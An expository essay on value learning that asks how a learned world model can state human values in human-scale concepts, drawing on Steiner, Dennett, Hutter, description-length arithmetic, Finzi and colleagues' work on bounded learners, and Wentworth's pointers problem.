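# Human-scale ontologies in value learning: getting a learned world model to describe values in human concepts

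## World models, levels of description and the question of scale

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment research that aims to build machines that infer what people want from evidence, such as what people say, do and choose, and then act on what they learn. Such a machine is called a *value learner*. The approach appeals to researchers because nobody knows how to write human values down directly. But it has a difficulty that becomes apparent only when one asks what the learner's conclusions are about.

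To reach any conclusion, the learner needs a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what it will observe and what its actions will lead to. Every world model has an *ontology*, the set of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. A weather model's ontology includes air pressure and humidity, and a chess program's includes pieces and squares. A value learner can only state a value in terms of its ontology, so a chess program could not represent a wish for rain.

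Models can describe the same events accurately at different *levels of description*, meaning how finely they divide the world. Ana's plan to go dancing on Friday night is an example. At the finest level, Ana is a vast number of particles, and her night is the path they take under the laws of physics. A physiologist would describe an organism with a climbing heart rate, muscles that burn glucose and a need for water by eleven. Her friends would describe someone who likes dancing, believes the club opens at nine and will therefore catch the half-past-eight bus. The bus company, if it counts her at all, would count her as one passenger in the age group that travels late on Fridays.

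A *coarse-graining* maps a finer level of description to a coarser one by grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state. For example, "Ana is dancing" covers an enormous number of particle arrangements, which can differ in which foot she has forward or how warm the room is. The bus company's figures discard even more detail, including which passenger was Ana.

A *human-scale ontology* is one whose basic terms are those people use to think and plan, such as persons, objects, activities and wants. "Scale" here has little to do with physical size, since people make plans about both viruses and nations. Ana's friends have a human-scale description of her, but the physicist and the bus company do not, even though the bus company's description is also about people.

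### Steiner's sketch

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner turned this into a research question in *New year, new research agenda post* (2022). He sketched a value learner with unlimited computing power. He made this unrealistic assumption because nobody could yet design a satisfactory value learner even with infinite computing power, which means the remaining obstacles are conceptual.

The learner begins by producing a huge variety of predictive models, from simple and limited to complicated and all-encompassing. Each model also includes a claim about a value function, which specifies which states are good for somebody. In Steiner's example, which is close to Ana's case, one model might treat "Charlie is dancing" as a basic property of the world, as an alternative to "Charlie is eating" and "Charlie is taking the bus". These phrases are only English labels for *latent variables*, quantities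 that the model infers from sense data and never observes directly. The model includes the claim that Charlie likes dancing, and from this it predicts that he will eat, then take the bus, then dance.

Next the learner has to score the candidates, using both rules and human labels. Steiner's toy version starts with rules that weigh each model's predictive accuracy against its complexity. A person then labels some sense data of the dancing as good, and further rules raise the score of every model that infers a valued state from that data.

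The learner can then use further rules to combine the models' ratings of future states, plans and actions. Steiner very tentatively suggests one way to do this, which is to translate each model's value function into the AI's *native ontology*, his term for the ontology of the AI's most predictive world model. The learner would then be conservative about any state or action to which the models give different ratings.

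Finally, the learner adjusts its rules slightly to respect people's preferences about how they are modelled, then runs the whole process again. For example, a smoker's behaviour may fit the hypothesis that he wants cigarettes, yet he may want to be modelled as having an addiction.

Steiner listed several steps that nobody knows how to carry out, which he called "miracles". One is finding scoring rules under which the top-ranked models express values in "a 'human-scale' ontology of the world" rather than in the terms of fundamental physics or cosmology. The list also includes finding a way to favour models that contain agents at all.

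The difficulty arises at the scoring step, because the toy rules don't mention levels of description. A model of Ana's atoms gets credit for prediction just as a model of her tastes does, and may well get more. The labels also help less than one might hope. A video of Ana on the dance floor, marked "good", also records a raised heart rate, a particular arrangement of matter, and a typical Friday crowd. If the label raises the score of every model that infers a valued state from the video, it can raise the scores of models at all four levels together.

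Older designs avoid the question by having a person write the model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 scheme in which a machine and a human pursue a goal that only the human knows, the designer specifies in advance what the human is and which events in the world count as the human's actions. As Steiner pointed out, nobody can do this for the real world, so the machine ends up with the values of whatever process fills "the agent-shaped hole" in the simplified model. When the machine learns its own model, the designer no longer fixes the level of description. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a later research agenda, raises a similar worry that a process compressing its model of the universe may abandon a language people can read for an alien one that suits the universe better.

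### Dennett's three stances

Much of Steiner's thinking about levels comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, particularly the account of prediction he first gave in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its move, which would work in principle but take an impractical amount of labour. From the *design stance*, one ignores the circuits, follows the program and assumes that the machine runs as its makers intended. From the *intentional stance*, one ignores the program as well, treats the machine as having goals and information, and predicts that it will play the best move it can find.

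Each step from the physical stance to the design stance and then to the intentional stance makes prediction easier but adds an assumption that may be false. Predictions from the design stance can fail when a fuse blows, and predictions from the intentional stance can fail when a program plays chess badly, even if every part works. Dennett held that the choice of stance is pragmatic. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it.

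Describing Ana as particles takes the physical stance. Describing her as an organism roughly takes the design stance, which Dennett (1981) extended to hearts and kidneys in *True Believers*. Describing her by what she wants takes the intentional stance. The bus company's description of Ana has no obvious place in this scheme, because the company predicts from frequencies and doesn't need to assume that anyone wants anything.

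*True Believers* also contains the thought experiment that bears most directly on value learning. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do by computing the motions of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they foresee the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. Dennett argued that if they see only this, they miss the objective fact that indefinitely many other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In a companion example, a Martian competes at prediction with a human who has overheard one side of a phone call and learned that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner and will pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every junction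 and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

A value learner with a very accurate physical model is in much the same position as the Martian. It could predict every movement Ana makes on Friday without any grouping under which this week's salsa and next week's tango count as the same activity. A statement of what she values needs that grouping. However, Dennett thought that beings who theorise and communicate must already view themselves as intentional systems, so the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they don't habitually apply them to humans. This only partly helps, because a system could have the concept of a want and still state its conclusions about Ana in other terms.

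Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used the Game of Life to examine how real coarser levels of description are. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Some cells form "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel across the grid, and with enough gliders one can build a computer of roughly ten trillion cells that plays chess. Someone who recognises the computer can predict the grid by thinking about chess moves instead of cells. Dennett described "a distinct ontological shift" between levels, since gliders persist and move and cells do neither.

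He tests whether a pattern is real by using *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down. Listing the 900 black and white dots in a picture one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with a few stray dots, describing it as "stripes, with these exceptions" takes fewer bits, so the stripes are a real pattern whether or not anybody notices them. However, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates the idea that a high-level model is a compressed version of fine-grained behaviour, and so weakens the usual case for calling such patterns real.

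Even if we accept the test as stated, it does not determine which level of description to use. Dennett described two people who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to call either of them wrong. Which pattern to use depends on how serious mistakes are and how much calculation one can do. Evolution and culture have largely settled those trade-offs for human beings, but nobody has settled them for an AI. So there is a fact about whether Ana's wants are a real pattern in her behaviour, but if Dennett is right, no further fact requires a learner to describe her in terms of those wants.

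### Why abstraction spreads

An obvious fix is to leave the AI's native ontology unconstrained and add a special module for people. The module would identify Ana as an agent with desires, and the native ontology would handle everything else.

Steiner's objection is that a model that represents a person's desire must also represent what the person wants. Suppose that someone wants to eat a strawberry. In a native ontology of molecules, the nearest match for the strawberry is a region of sugars, water and cell walls, and the nearest match for eating it is a long chain of mechanical and chemical events. But "eat", as the person means it, depends on human abilities and purposes, and "strawberry" means a thing that one can buy, wash and enjoy. Steiner made the same point in *The AI is the model* about wanting to go to the gym, where the model needs matching abstractions for "go" and "gym" as well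 as for the person. He summarized this as "abstraction is contagious". In Ana's case, the model also needs matching abstractions for the music, the floor, her friends, the bus and Friday.

A strawberry is a set of molecular arrangements, so a sufficiently detailed model already contains it. Steiner's argument still holds, because a molecular model provides no basis for grouping those arrangements together and excluding a wax replica or a strawberry crushed underfoot. That basis comes from what people do with strawberries, so anyone who supplies the correct grouping reintroduces the human-scale concept.

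Two older ideas from the study of animals help show how far a world model can depend on the agent that has it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as it exists for a particular organism. His famous example is the tick, which is blind and deaf and waits on a twig until it smells the butyric acid that mammals give off, then drops. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he writes that the tick picks out butyric acid alone from the things around it, and that what an animal perceives and what it does together "form one closed unit". The tick's world does not include the forest as a botanist knows it.

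The psychologist James J. Gibson described the environment in terms of action. He used the word *affordance* for something the environment offers an animal, for good or ill, and in *The Theory of Affordances* he even suggested that animals perceive affordances directly. Steiner gives the example of a door, which affords opening and locking to most people, while an experienced thief may mainly see ways around it.

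On this view, a model that can express what Ana wants has to cover her whole umwelt and describe it in terms of what it lets her do. It need not cover the whole universe at that level, since the interior of the Sun plays no part in her plans for Friday. The model also won't be identical for everyone, as the example of the thief shows. People's psychological theories of one another have changed over history too, so the meaning of "human-scale" is somewhat imprecise.

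### What a solution must deliver

The first requirement, stated by Steiner, is that the models that score highest should express values in human-scale terms. Steiner doubts that any neutral principle would find the correct level of description without asking people. In *Goodhart*, the closing essay of a series on how learned values go wrong, he argued that inferring preferences requires choosing a model of people and their environment, and that this choice should come from learning how people want to be modelled. A central disagreement among the proposed remedies is whether he is right or whether the structure of the world mostly determines the correct level.

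The learned values also have to extend to new situations as people would extend them. Labels cover only past cases, so a model that tied Ana's enjoyment to a certain gait could match every recorded Friday and then, after an accident, classify a wheelchair user as unable to dance. Copying human judgements is not a safe substitute, because people don't know how to judge every case. Steiner observed that a system that only imitates them might not endorse the concrete steps that lead to a cure for cancer, since people would not know to endorse them.

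A planner must also be able to use the result. In practice, it would have to keep going back to the abstract model while it plans. Steiner allowed that a complete understanding of humans might, in theory, make it possible to extract a utility function, a single table of how good each outcome is, and hand it to a separate planning system. But the table would have to cover entire histories of the world, because human concepts often involve duration and change (dancing, for example, happens over time), and it would be too large to build or consult.

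That leaves a choice about which models the AI should plan in, which Steiner listed among his open problems. It could plan in the human-scale models, where the values are expressed but much detail is missing. Or it could plan in its native ontology, which gives the best predictions, but then it needs *ontology translation*, a way to restate "Ana goes dancing" in terms of a model that may contain neither Ana nor dancing.

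## Why rewarding prediction and simplicity favours physics and cosmology

The toy rule in Steiner's sketch scores each model on how well it predicts and how complicated it is. The theory of scoring models this way is well developed, but for a learner with unlimited computing power, it favours programs that simulate particles or a whole universe and gives almost no guidance about what anybody values.

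### Measuring models in bits

The theory goes back to Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts a sequence of observations by considering every hypothesis that a computer could run. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, each hypothesis h starts with a weight of 2^−K(h). K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity of h, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observations so far. It then predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the updated weights.

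If a computable process of complexity K generates the observations, the method's total expected error over an unlimited future is guaranteed to be at most about 0.69 × K. The error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it averages over infinitely many hypotheses and a program can only approximate that average. Researchers use the method as an ideal against which to judge real learners.

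However, the guarantee covers only predictions. Two programs with the same length and the same output have the same weight, whatever they represent internally. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with diamonds. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam's output well. We know the meaning only of the program's output, because only the output has to match the webcam.

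A more practical relative of Solomonoff induction picks a single model. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines the best hypothesis H for data D as the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data with its help. People call this a *two-part code*. The second part is a measure of surprise. If the model gave an event a probability of 1/8, recording that event costs three bits, and if the model was certain of it, recording it costs nothing. Minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising 2^−L(H) times the probability of the data, so the two-part code picks the hypothesis that a Bayesian with Solomonoff-style weights would consider most probable.

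The computer scientist Marcus Hutter illustrates the trade-off with the string 110010010000111111011010101000, which looks like a series of coin flips but is also the start of π in binary. A coin-flip model is very short, but it needs one bit for every digit. A program that computes π is longer but needs no further bits for the digits, so it uses fewer bits in total only if the string is long enough.

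### When a finer model overtakes a coarser one

The same thing happens with levels of description. Suppose a camera films the club where Ana dances, and a learner has two models of the footage. The coarse model has people, music and dance steps. The fine model adds detailed physiology, including how muscles tire and how a tired dancer shifts her weight. As an illustration, say the fine model takes 500,000 more bits to write down and saves an average of 0.01 bit per observation.

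The fine model has the worse total until it has saved 500,000 bits, which takes 500,000 / 0.01 = 50 million observations. At one observation per video frame and 30 frames per second, that is about 19 days of footage. After 100 million frames the fine model is ahead by 500,000 bits, which a Bayesian would read as odds of 2^500,000 to 1 in its favour. A smaller saving per frame only delays this result. If the fine model saved 0.0001 bit per frame, it would take a little over five years to catch up.

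A model is penalised once for its length but at every observation for its errors. If finer detail keeps improving the predictions, a complexity penalty can therefore delay the switch to a more detailed model but not prevent it.

That condition is hard to meet when the data come from a camera, because knowing that Ana is dancing barely helps to predict which pixel will brighten next. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimated how much of the information in various datasets a neural network of limited size can turn into learned structure. For a collection of small images, over 99% of the information was detail that such a network could not predict, such as exact pixel values. Much of that may be noise that no model could predict. But exact pixels make up so much of the total that a model would save many bits by predicting even a small part of them, and a better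 theory of what people want would hardly help it do so.

Choosing a programming language in which "person" and "dance" are basic commands would give human-scale models only a fixed head start. Kolmogorov complexity does depend on the computer that runs the programs, and for any string, however complicated, someone could build a computer on which its complexity is one bit. But switching between two given languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. In the illustration above, a head start of 500,000 bits lasted 19 days.

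### A universe and an address

The illustration assumed that the finer model is longer, but even that may be wrong for fundamental physics. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated the length of a program for the known laws. He allowed about three pages for the standard model of particle physics and gravity in formal logic, including the mathematics they rely on, and about ten pages for a program that simulates them. That comes to 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and he guessed that the shortest program might be a tenth as long. He called these numbers a rule of thumb and acknowledged that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent and that nobody has shown how to turn them into a working simulation.

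Still, a human-scale model would need far more than ten pages, because it needs entries for buses, salsa, friendship, hangovers and everything else that matters to people. A program for the laws of physics doesn't need separate entries for chemistry and biology, since they follow from those laws, at least in principle.

A learner sees only the output of one camera, though, not the whole universe. Hutter therefore splits a complete theory into a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the data so far, he selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

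Locating the observer takes few bits. Hutter imagines listing all the stars that have ever existed in order of their creation. There are very roughly 3 × 10^22 of them, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33. The full address is 111 bits, about as much as 14 characters of plain text. However, s must also contain a rule for turning the physical events around a camera into the camera's data. The count excludes this rule, and Hutter does not estimate its length.

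The score has to include the length of the address, which specifies where in a theory's output to look, because otherwise absurd theories would score best. Hutter gives the example of the string made by writing out all the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A very short program can print this string, and it contains every finite string, including a perfect record of our universe. But using it for prediction requires an address for that record, which takes as many bits as the record itself. A theory of particles needs only a short address, so it avoids this problem.

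The winning program may contain the entire universe, even though the camera only films a club. A particle model of the club alone would have to list how all its particles were arranged at the start of the evening, and that list would be enormous. If the early universe was simple to describe, it may take a shorter program to start there, run the laws of physics forward for 14 billion years and specify where and when to find the club. In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner mentions fundamental physics and cosmology as two wrong places for values to end up, but under this scoring rule a single program may lead to both.

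Chance complicates the story. According to most physicists, quantum events are truly random, so the laws and a starting state do not determine whether Ana, salsa or the human species ever appears. For theories with chance in them, Hutter uses a three-part total:

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|,

where Q gives the probabilities of different universes, S gives the probabilities of what the observer sees in them, and P(o) is the resulting probability of the actual observations o. The last term can be huge. Every accident of history that shows up in the data adds to it, and that includes the existence of salsa.

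But this hardly helps the human-scale models. They can't derive salsa from anything simpler either, so they must include it as a fact, and they are no better at predicting quantum events. If the physical theory gives the true probabilities, no other model can encode the data in fewer bits on average. To do better overall, a human-scale model would have to be shorter itself, and Hutter's estimate suggests that it isn't. Nobody has counted the bits for both kinds of model, so the argument is plausible but well short of a proof.

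Hutter's comparison of ancient astronomical models shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. An Earth-centred model describes the sky almost as we see it, so its s is simple, but its q is full of epicycles. Putting the Sun at the centre makes q simpler but adds a change of coordinates to s. If both models predict equally well, the Sun-centred one ranks higher if it simplifies q more than it complicates s. A human-scale model resembles the Earth-centred one because it stays close to how things look to us and needs a long list of particulars.

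Hutter also rejects keeping several theories for different scales. Where two theories disagree, he argues, we need a single one that covers both domains, and we should treat all the others as approximations to it. He describes a string of bits as the only thing an observer really has, and calls all higher ontologies "pure 'imagination'". Dennett accepted that Jones and Brown could each keep the pattern that suited their purposes. Hutter's rule does not permit this, because it compares all models by a single number.

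### Adding a value function to the score

The discussion of the score has so far left out values, but the value claim in each of Steiner's models takes up bits too. The rest of this argument is derived from the scoring rule, and none of the works above contains it in this form.

Write W for the part of a model that describes the world and V for its value claim. The total is then

L(W) + L(V given W) + L(D given W and V).

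In a human-scale W where dancing is a basic term, the claim "Ana likes dancing" might take 20 bits to state. Without the claim, the model might give Ana an even chance of going dancing on any Friday. With it, the model might give a 90% chance, which is also how often she goes. The claim then saves about half a bit per Friday, so after 38 Fridays it has saved more bits than it took to state. (These numbers, too, are only illustrations.) In a model like this, the data do support a correct claim about Ana's values.

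Now suppose W contains only particles. It has no term for dancing, so V has to include a procedure for determining whether anyone in an arrangement of particles is dancing. If that procedure takes up five million bits and saves half a bit every Friday, it would take about 190,000 years to save as many bits as it uses.

In fact, the claim would never make up for its own length, because in a complete physical model it doesn't shorten the description of the data at all. The particles in Ana's brain and muscles already determine what she will do, or the probabilities if chance plays a part. Once the model has used that information, adding that she likes dancing doesn't change any prediction. L(D given W and V) is therefore the same for every V, so only length separates one value claim from another, and the shortest is something trivial, such as "all states are equally good".

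Under the bare scoring rule, a learner with a physical ontology ends up with empty values, rather than the strange values about particles that one might expect. More data cannot help, because every additional observation is equally compatible with every V. The value claim that is shortest in the chosen programming language therefore ranks first however much data the learner sees. The choice of language matters less for world models, because enough data can overcome any head start it gives one of them.

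Steiner's toy rule also uses human labels, but these constrain V only weakly. A V on which everything is good infers a valued state from every clip marked "good", so it earns as much credit as any other V. Suppose people also label some clips "bad", and the learner has to account for the labels in bits. Listing n yes-or-no labels takes n bits, so a value claim that predicts them perfectly can save at most n bits. The five-million-bit definition of dancing would therefore need more than five million labels to be worth including. With fewer labels, a bare list does better than the definition, and so does any crude rule that happens to separate the clips, such as one that measures the vibration of the air. The 20-bit claim in the human-scale model needs only a few dozen labels.

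Human-scale models also have problems, and there is a proof that favouring simpler models cannot separate a person's preferences from their irrationality. But the data provide some evidence about V in a human-scale model, and none in the complete physical model.

### Steiner's narrow band

Steiner had stated the underlying worry more briefly in 2019. He claimed that human values appear only in a narrow range of levels of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and that an AI scored only on prediction will be pushed toward modelling the world at lower levels. He had in mind an AI with plentiful resources.

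One objection is that people care about their bodies and about whole populations. Steiner replied that his claim is about the concepts people use when they care about such things. Someone who wants to stay healthy has a fairly abstract concept of health in mind and doesn't specify what each organelle in their cells should be doing.

The description-length argument supports one half of his claim. It explains why a score based on prediction pushes an unlimited learner down towards physics, and why a penalty for complexity won't stop this. It gives no comparable reason to expect a learner to go past the upper edge of the band. A learner that has to predict what Ana's camera records gains nothing by discarding the information that she is Ana. Only a learner that sees aggregate data, as the bus company does, or that lacks the memory to track individuals would have reason to use population statistics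 instead. Cosmology doesn't lie beyond the upper edge either, because the program that contains the whole universe still works at the level of particles.

As for the zone being narrow, that is a separate claim about where values can be stated, and nothing about prediction scores establishes it.

### What limited computing power changes

The strongest reply to all this is that no such learner can exist, because real learners have to finish their calculations and cannot simulate every particle. Hutter deliberately set this issue aside because he wanted to judge theories by their truth and held that tractability has no bearing on it. Steiner's sketch also assumes unlimited computing power. Ana's body contains several times 10^27 atoms, while training a large language model the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 10^25 operations. Even one operation per atom, for a single instant, would take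 hundreds of times as many operations as training the model.

Finzi and colleagues turned this reply into mathematics. They keep the two-part code but admit only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps T. The best model is then the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among the programs fast enough to qualify, where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the expected cost of the data X. A program that simulates the universe doesn't lose under this rule. It is simply ineligible.

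A short explanation of some data helps a learner only if the learner has time to find it and run it, so limiting that time can drastically change how much information the data contains for the learner. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small secret seed into a long string of digits. For a learner with no time limit, the string contains almost no information beyond the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators of this kind exist, the string is almost entirely random for any learner limited to a practical amount of time.

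Their main example of how levels of description arise is the Game of Life, the source of Dennett's gliders. A learner with unlimited compute only needs to apply the game's rule repeatedly. A learner that cannot run that many steps has to look for shortcuts, such as recognising blocks, oscillators and gliders and learning how fast each kind moves and what happens when they collide. The resulting program is longer than the rule, but it finishes within the learner's limit on steps. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, and they expect a proof to be hard.

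They did test a simpler relative, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict the row many steps ahead. One design had to output the final state directly, while another could work through the intermediate states. Below a certain amount of compute, the direct design gave the better total. With more compute, it predicted better and its learned program became longer. The researchers attribute this to it learning more kinds of moving pattern and more of their interactions. Above that amount, the step-by-step design suddenly did better, and the length of the best program dropped sharply. The researchers think the network had probably learned the simple rule and was now simulating the row exactly.

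This result is encouraging for human-scale values in one respect, because it shows that a limited learner can have good reason to use objects and their behaviour instead of the underlying rule, without anyone telling it to. But it also shows a small version of what Steiner feared, since the learner dropped the higher-level description once it had enough computing power to use the lower-level one. Finzi and colleagues think that such a switch is unusual. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, and they doubt that any physically possible observer could have enough of it to make simulating the basic laws worthwhile. The arithmetic about Ana's atoms suggests that they are right about the physics of a nightclub.

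So a real learner will mix levels of description, and its top-ranked model will not simply be a simulation of particles or of the universe. An Arbital article suggests that such an agent might think about wings when it designs an aircraft, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it builds a reactor. According to the article, nobody had proposed a formal theory of probability for models with several levels, even assuming unlimited computing power.

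The arithmetic of the 50 million observations still holds, because it applies to any two models that the learner has the compute to run. More detail is still favoured whenever it keeps improving the predictions. But the learner is now pushed towards whatever detail predicts the data best within its compute limits, rather than down to particles. In Ana's case, that might be the rhythm of her phone's signal, the texture of her coat on camera or some statistical regularity that has no name in any human language. Her wants are useful to a limited learner too, and may be among the best shortcuts available, but they have no special status among the other shortcuts.

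The argument about idle value claims still holds in a weaker form. A learner that cannot calculate Ana's behaviour from physics can save bits by noting that she likes dancing, so the data provide some evidence about V. But the claim saves bits only where the rest of the model predicts her behaviour poorly. If the model already contains "Ana goes out on 90% of Fridays", then "Ana likes dancing" adds little on an ordinary Friday and becomes useful only when something unusual happens, such as the club closing and Ana looking for another one. The better a model predicts habits directly, the fewer observations remain that could determine its claims about what people want.

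Limited computing power also doesn't guarantee that the learner will use the same shortcuts as humans. Human concepts suit a brain with a short memory and a body to look after, while a data centre has different limits. Finzi and colleagues note that their measure counts how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. They also found that a network learned more from the same chess games when each record gave the final position before the moves rather than after them. Networks trained in that order were better at judging which side had the advantage. If the order of the data can change what a network learns about chess, two learners with equal computing power could easily end up with different concepts of an evening out. A designer could deliberately impose limits that bring a machine's concepts closer to human ones.

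The learner's limits on memory and computation can also change. According to Arbital's article, an agent would probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. Similarly, a learner could start with a good concept of dancing, acquire more memory or a faster algorithm, and reorganise its model around categories that predict the footage slightly better. It would then lose the term in which it had recorded what Ana likes, even though it had discovered no new physics.

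## How the level of description changes what is valued

A learner that replaces one concept of dancing with another may keep giving the right answers for years, because descriptions at different levels often agree on every recorded case. It can take a new kind of case to reveal which description the learner is using.

### Two descriptions of health

In 2019, while defending his claim that values appear only in a narrow band of levels of description, Steiner used health as an example. He wrote that the everyday idea of being healthy and a description of one's organs might lead to the same choices with present technology, but might not with more advanced technology. Someone who wants to be healthy could be content to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve a lower-level description of their body would object.

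Suppose a value learner has ten years of Ana's medical records, in which she has marked each month good or bad. One hypothesis is that she marks a month good when she can do what she wants without pain and expects this to continue. Another is that she marks it good when her heart, lungs and kidneys all give normal readings, including a resting pulse between 60 and 100. Both hypotheses predict "bad" for the month when she had pneumonia and "good" for the months when she danced every Friday.

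Ana's heart fails, and a surgeon offers her a pump that moves blood in a steady stream. She would be able to dance again, but she would have no pulse. She would count as recovered under the everyday description but as being in a terrible state under the organ description, so a machine that relied on the organ description might advise against the operation. The organ description would also wrongly count Ana as perfectly healthy if she were permanently unconscious and machines kept every reading in range.

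More records from before the operation cannot help the learner choose between the two hypotheses, because both fit them equally well. Both save the same number of bits, so the shorter one ranks higher. The list of normal readings is shorter in a model whose basic terms are organs, while the everyday version is shorter in a human-scale model. The level of description can therefore determine how the learner extends Ana's values to cases she has never labelled. This matters more in planning, because a planner searches for new options, where the two hypotheses are most likely to disagree.

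Some people want to keep the body they were born with, and for them the organ description may be more accurate. So the learner can't always choose the more abstract description. It has to find out which one the person means.

### Whether better learning is enough

Steiner gave the example to a commenter who doubted that there was a special problem. The commenter pointed out that people care about their bodies and about large populations, and argued that knowledge of the level below human values should be welcome. In the commenter's view, an AI that found a good way to express those values in lower-level terms would be doing what a well-designed AI should do. The commenter also noted that no two brains encode concepts in the same way, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn its people's values reasonably well.

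Lower-level knowledge helps in achieving an aim. A doctor who understands cells can do more for Ana than one who doesn't, but still aims at health as Ana understands it. The commenter's proposal restates the aim itself at the lower level, which works only if the restatement gives the right answer about the steady-flow pump and about inventions nobody has thought of yet.

Steiner accepted the comparison with foreigners but took it to show that people who agree on all everyday cases can still reach very different conclusions about imagined utopias, or about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. He also suspected that visitors succeed by learning which concepts their hosts use, and that they would probably do much worse if they saw only a snippet of behaviour and couldn't ask about values. He thought many value learning schemes put an AI in that position.

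The commenter responded that Steiner was describing ordinary generalisation, or performing well on cases outside the training data. Machine learning researchers already treat this as a central problem, and anyone who builds a very capable AI may have to solve it anyway. The generalisation doesn't have to be perfect, because a system can notice when its models may not apply and ask for help. The commenter suggested that the system find all the generalisations that seem reasonable, construct cases where they give different answers, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remain. Researchers call this *active learning*. Ana's learner would come up with the steady-flow pump itself and ask her about it long before she needed one.

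Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes a similar difficulty, which it calls the "value generalization problem". People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

Steiner replied that generalisation covers several different tasks. A learner may only have to predict more answers like those it has already seen. It may have to go further, as when it has seen the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and must write 33. Or it may have to do better than its teachers, like a program that learns from human players and then plays Atari games at a superhuman level. Getting better at the first task does not necessarily help with the harder ones.

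Steiner added that data alone never determine how to generalize from them. For example, a training technique called dropout encourages a neural network to learn smooth boundaries between categories. It improves image recognition because the categories people care about usually have smooth boundaries, which the designers knew when they chose the technique. Steiner thought people would have to work hard to supply the equivalent knowledge for human values, whereas the commenter thought a system could acquire it from other data.

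The commenter seems right that the health example is a failure of generalisation, and asking about the pump would probably resolve it. But active learning works only if the everyday concept is among the candidates, and a learner whose models contain only organs may never generate that concept. The person's answers also have to be about what she cares about, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

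### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening out of sight. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, she may not notice it in the pictures, and so rank that world as high as a similar one without a genocide. If a few pictures do show news reports of mass graves and she ranks them low, the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

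People want there to be no genocide whether or not they hear about it, so an AI should pursue the things people value, not their estimates of those things. Wentworth argues that this goal is hard even to define, because people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models.

He made the point precise with a simplified human who reasons perfectly. Her world model is a network of causes and effects over a set of variables, X. Most of these are latent, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A utility function u(X) gives the value of each state, and she chooses the action a that maximises

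E[u(X) | do(a)],

which is the utility she expects if she takes that action. She doesn't need to work out every variable, because she only has to compare the effects of her options. This is how she can value the happiness of a stranger whom she will never meet or even think about.

An observer who sees only her behaviour cannot recover u. In the discussion of his post, Wentworth showed that one can average out the latent variables and define a new utility function,

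u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)],

where o stands for everything she observes. An agent that maximised u′ would take exactly the same actions. Yet u concerns the state of the world, while u′ concerns only what she observes and does. If Ana visits her grandmother every Sunday, she may want her grandmother to be happy, or she may only want the kind of experience that suggests a happy grandmother. Her visits fit both.

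Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of its pictures doesn't remove the difficulty. People would have to predict the actions' results with their own models, which may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into those models. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have made no sense to premodern thinkers.

The AI could use its own, better model instead, but that model may lack the inputs to u. For example, someone may value the happiness of ghosts, but a good model of the world contains no ghosts. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a similar loss within a single machine. The machine's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. That goal becomes unclear when the machine adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. An AI therefore has to choose between a human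 model that may predict badly and a better model that may not contain what the human values.

Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth thinks at least some latent variables match something real. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Concepts like this are candidates for natural abstractions.

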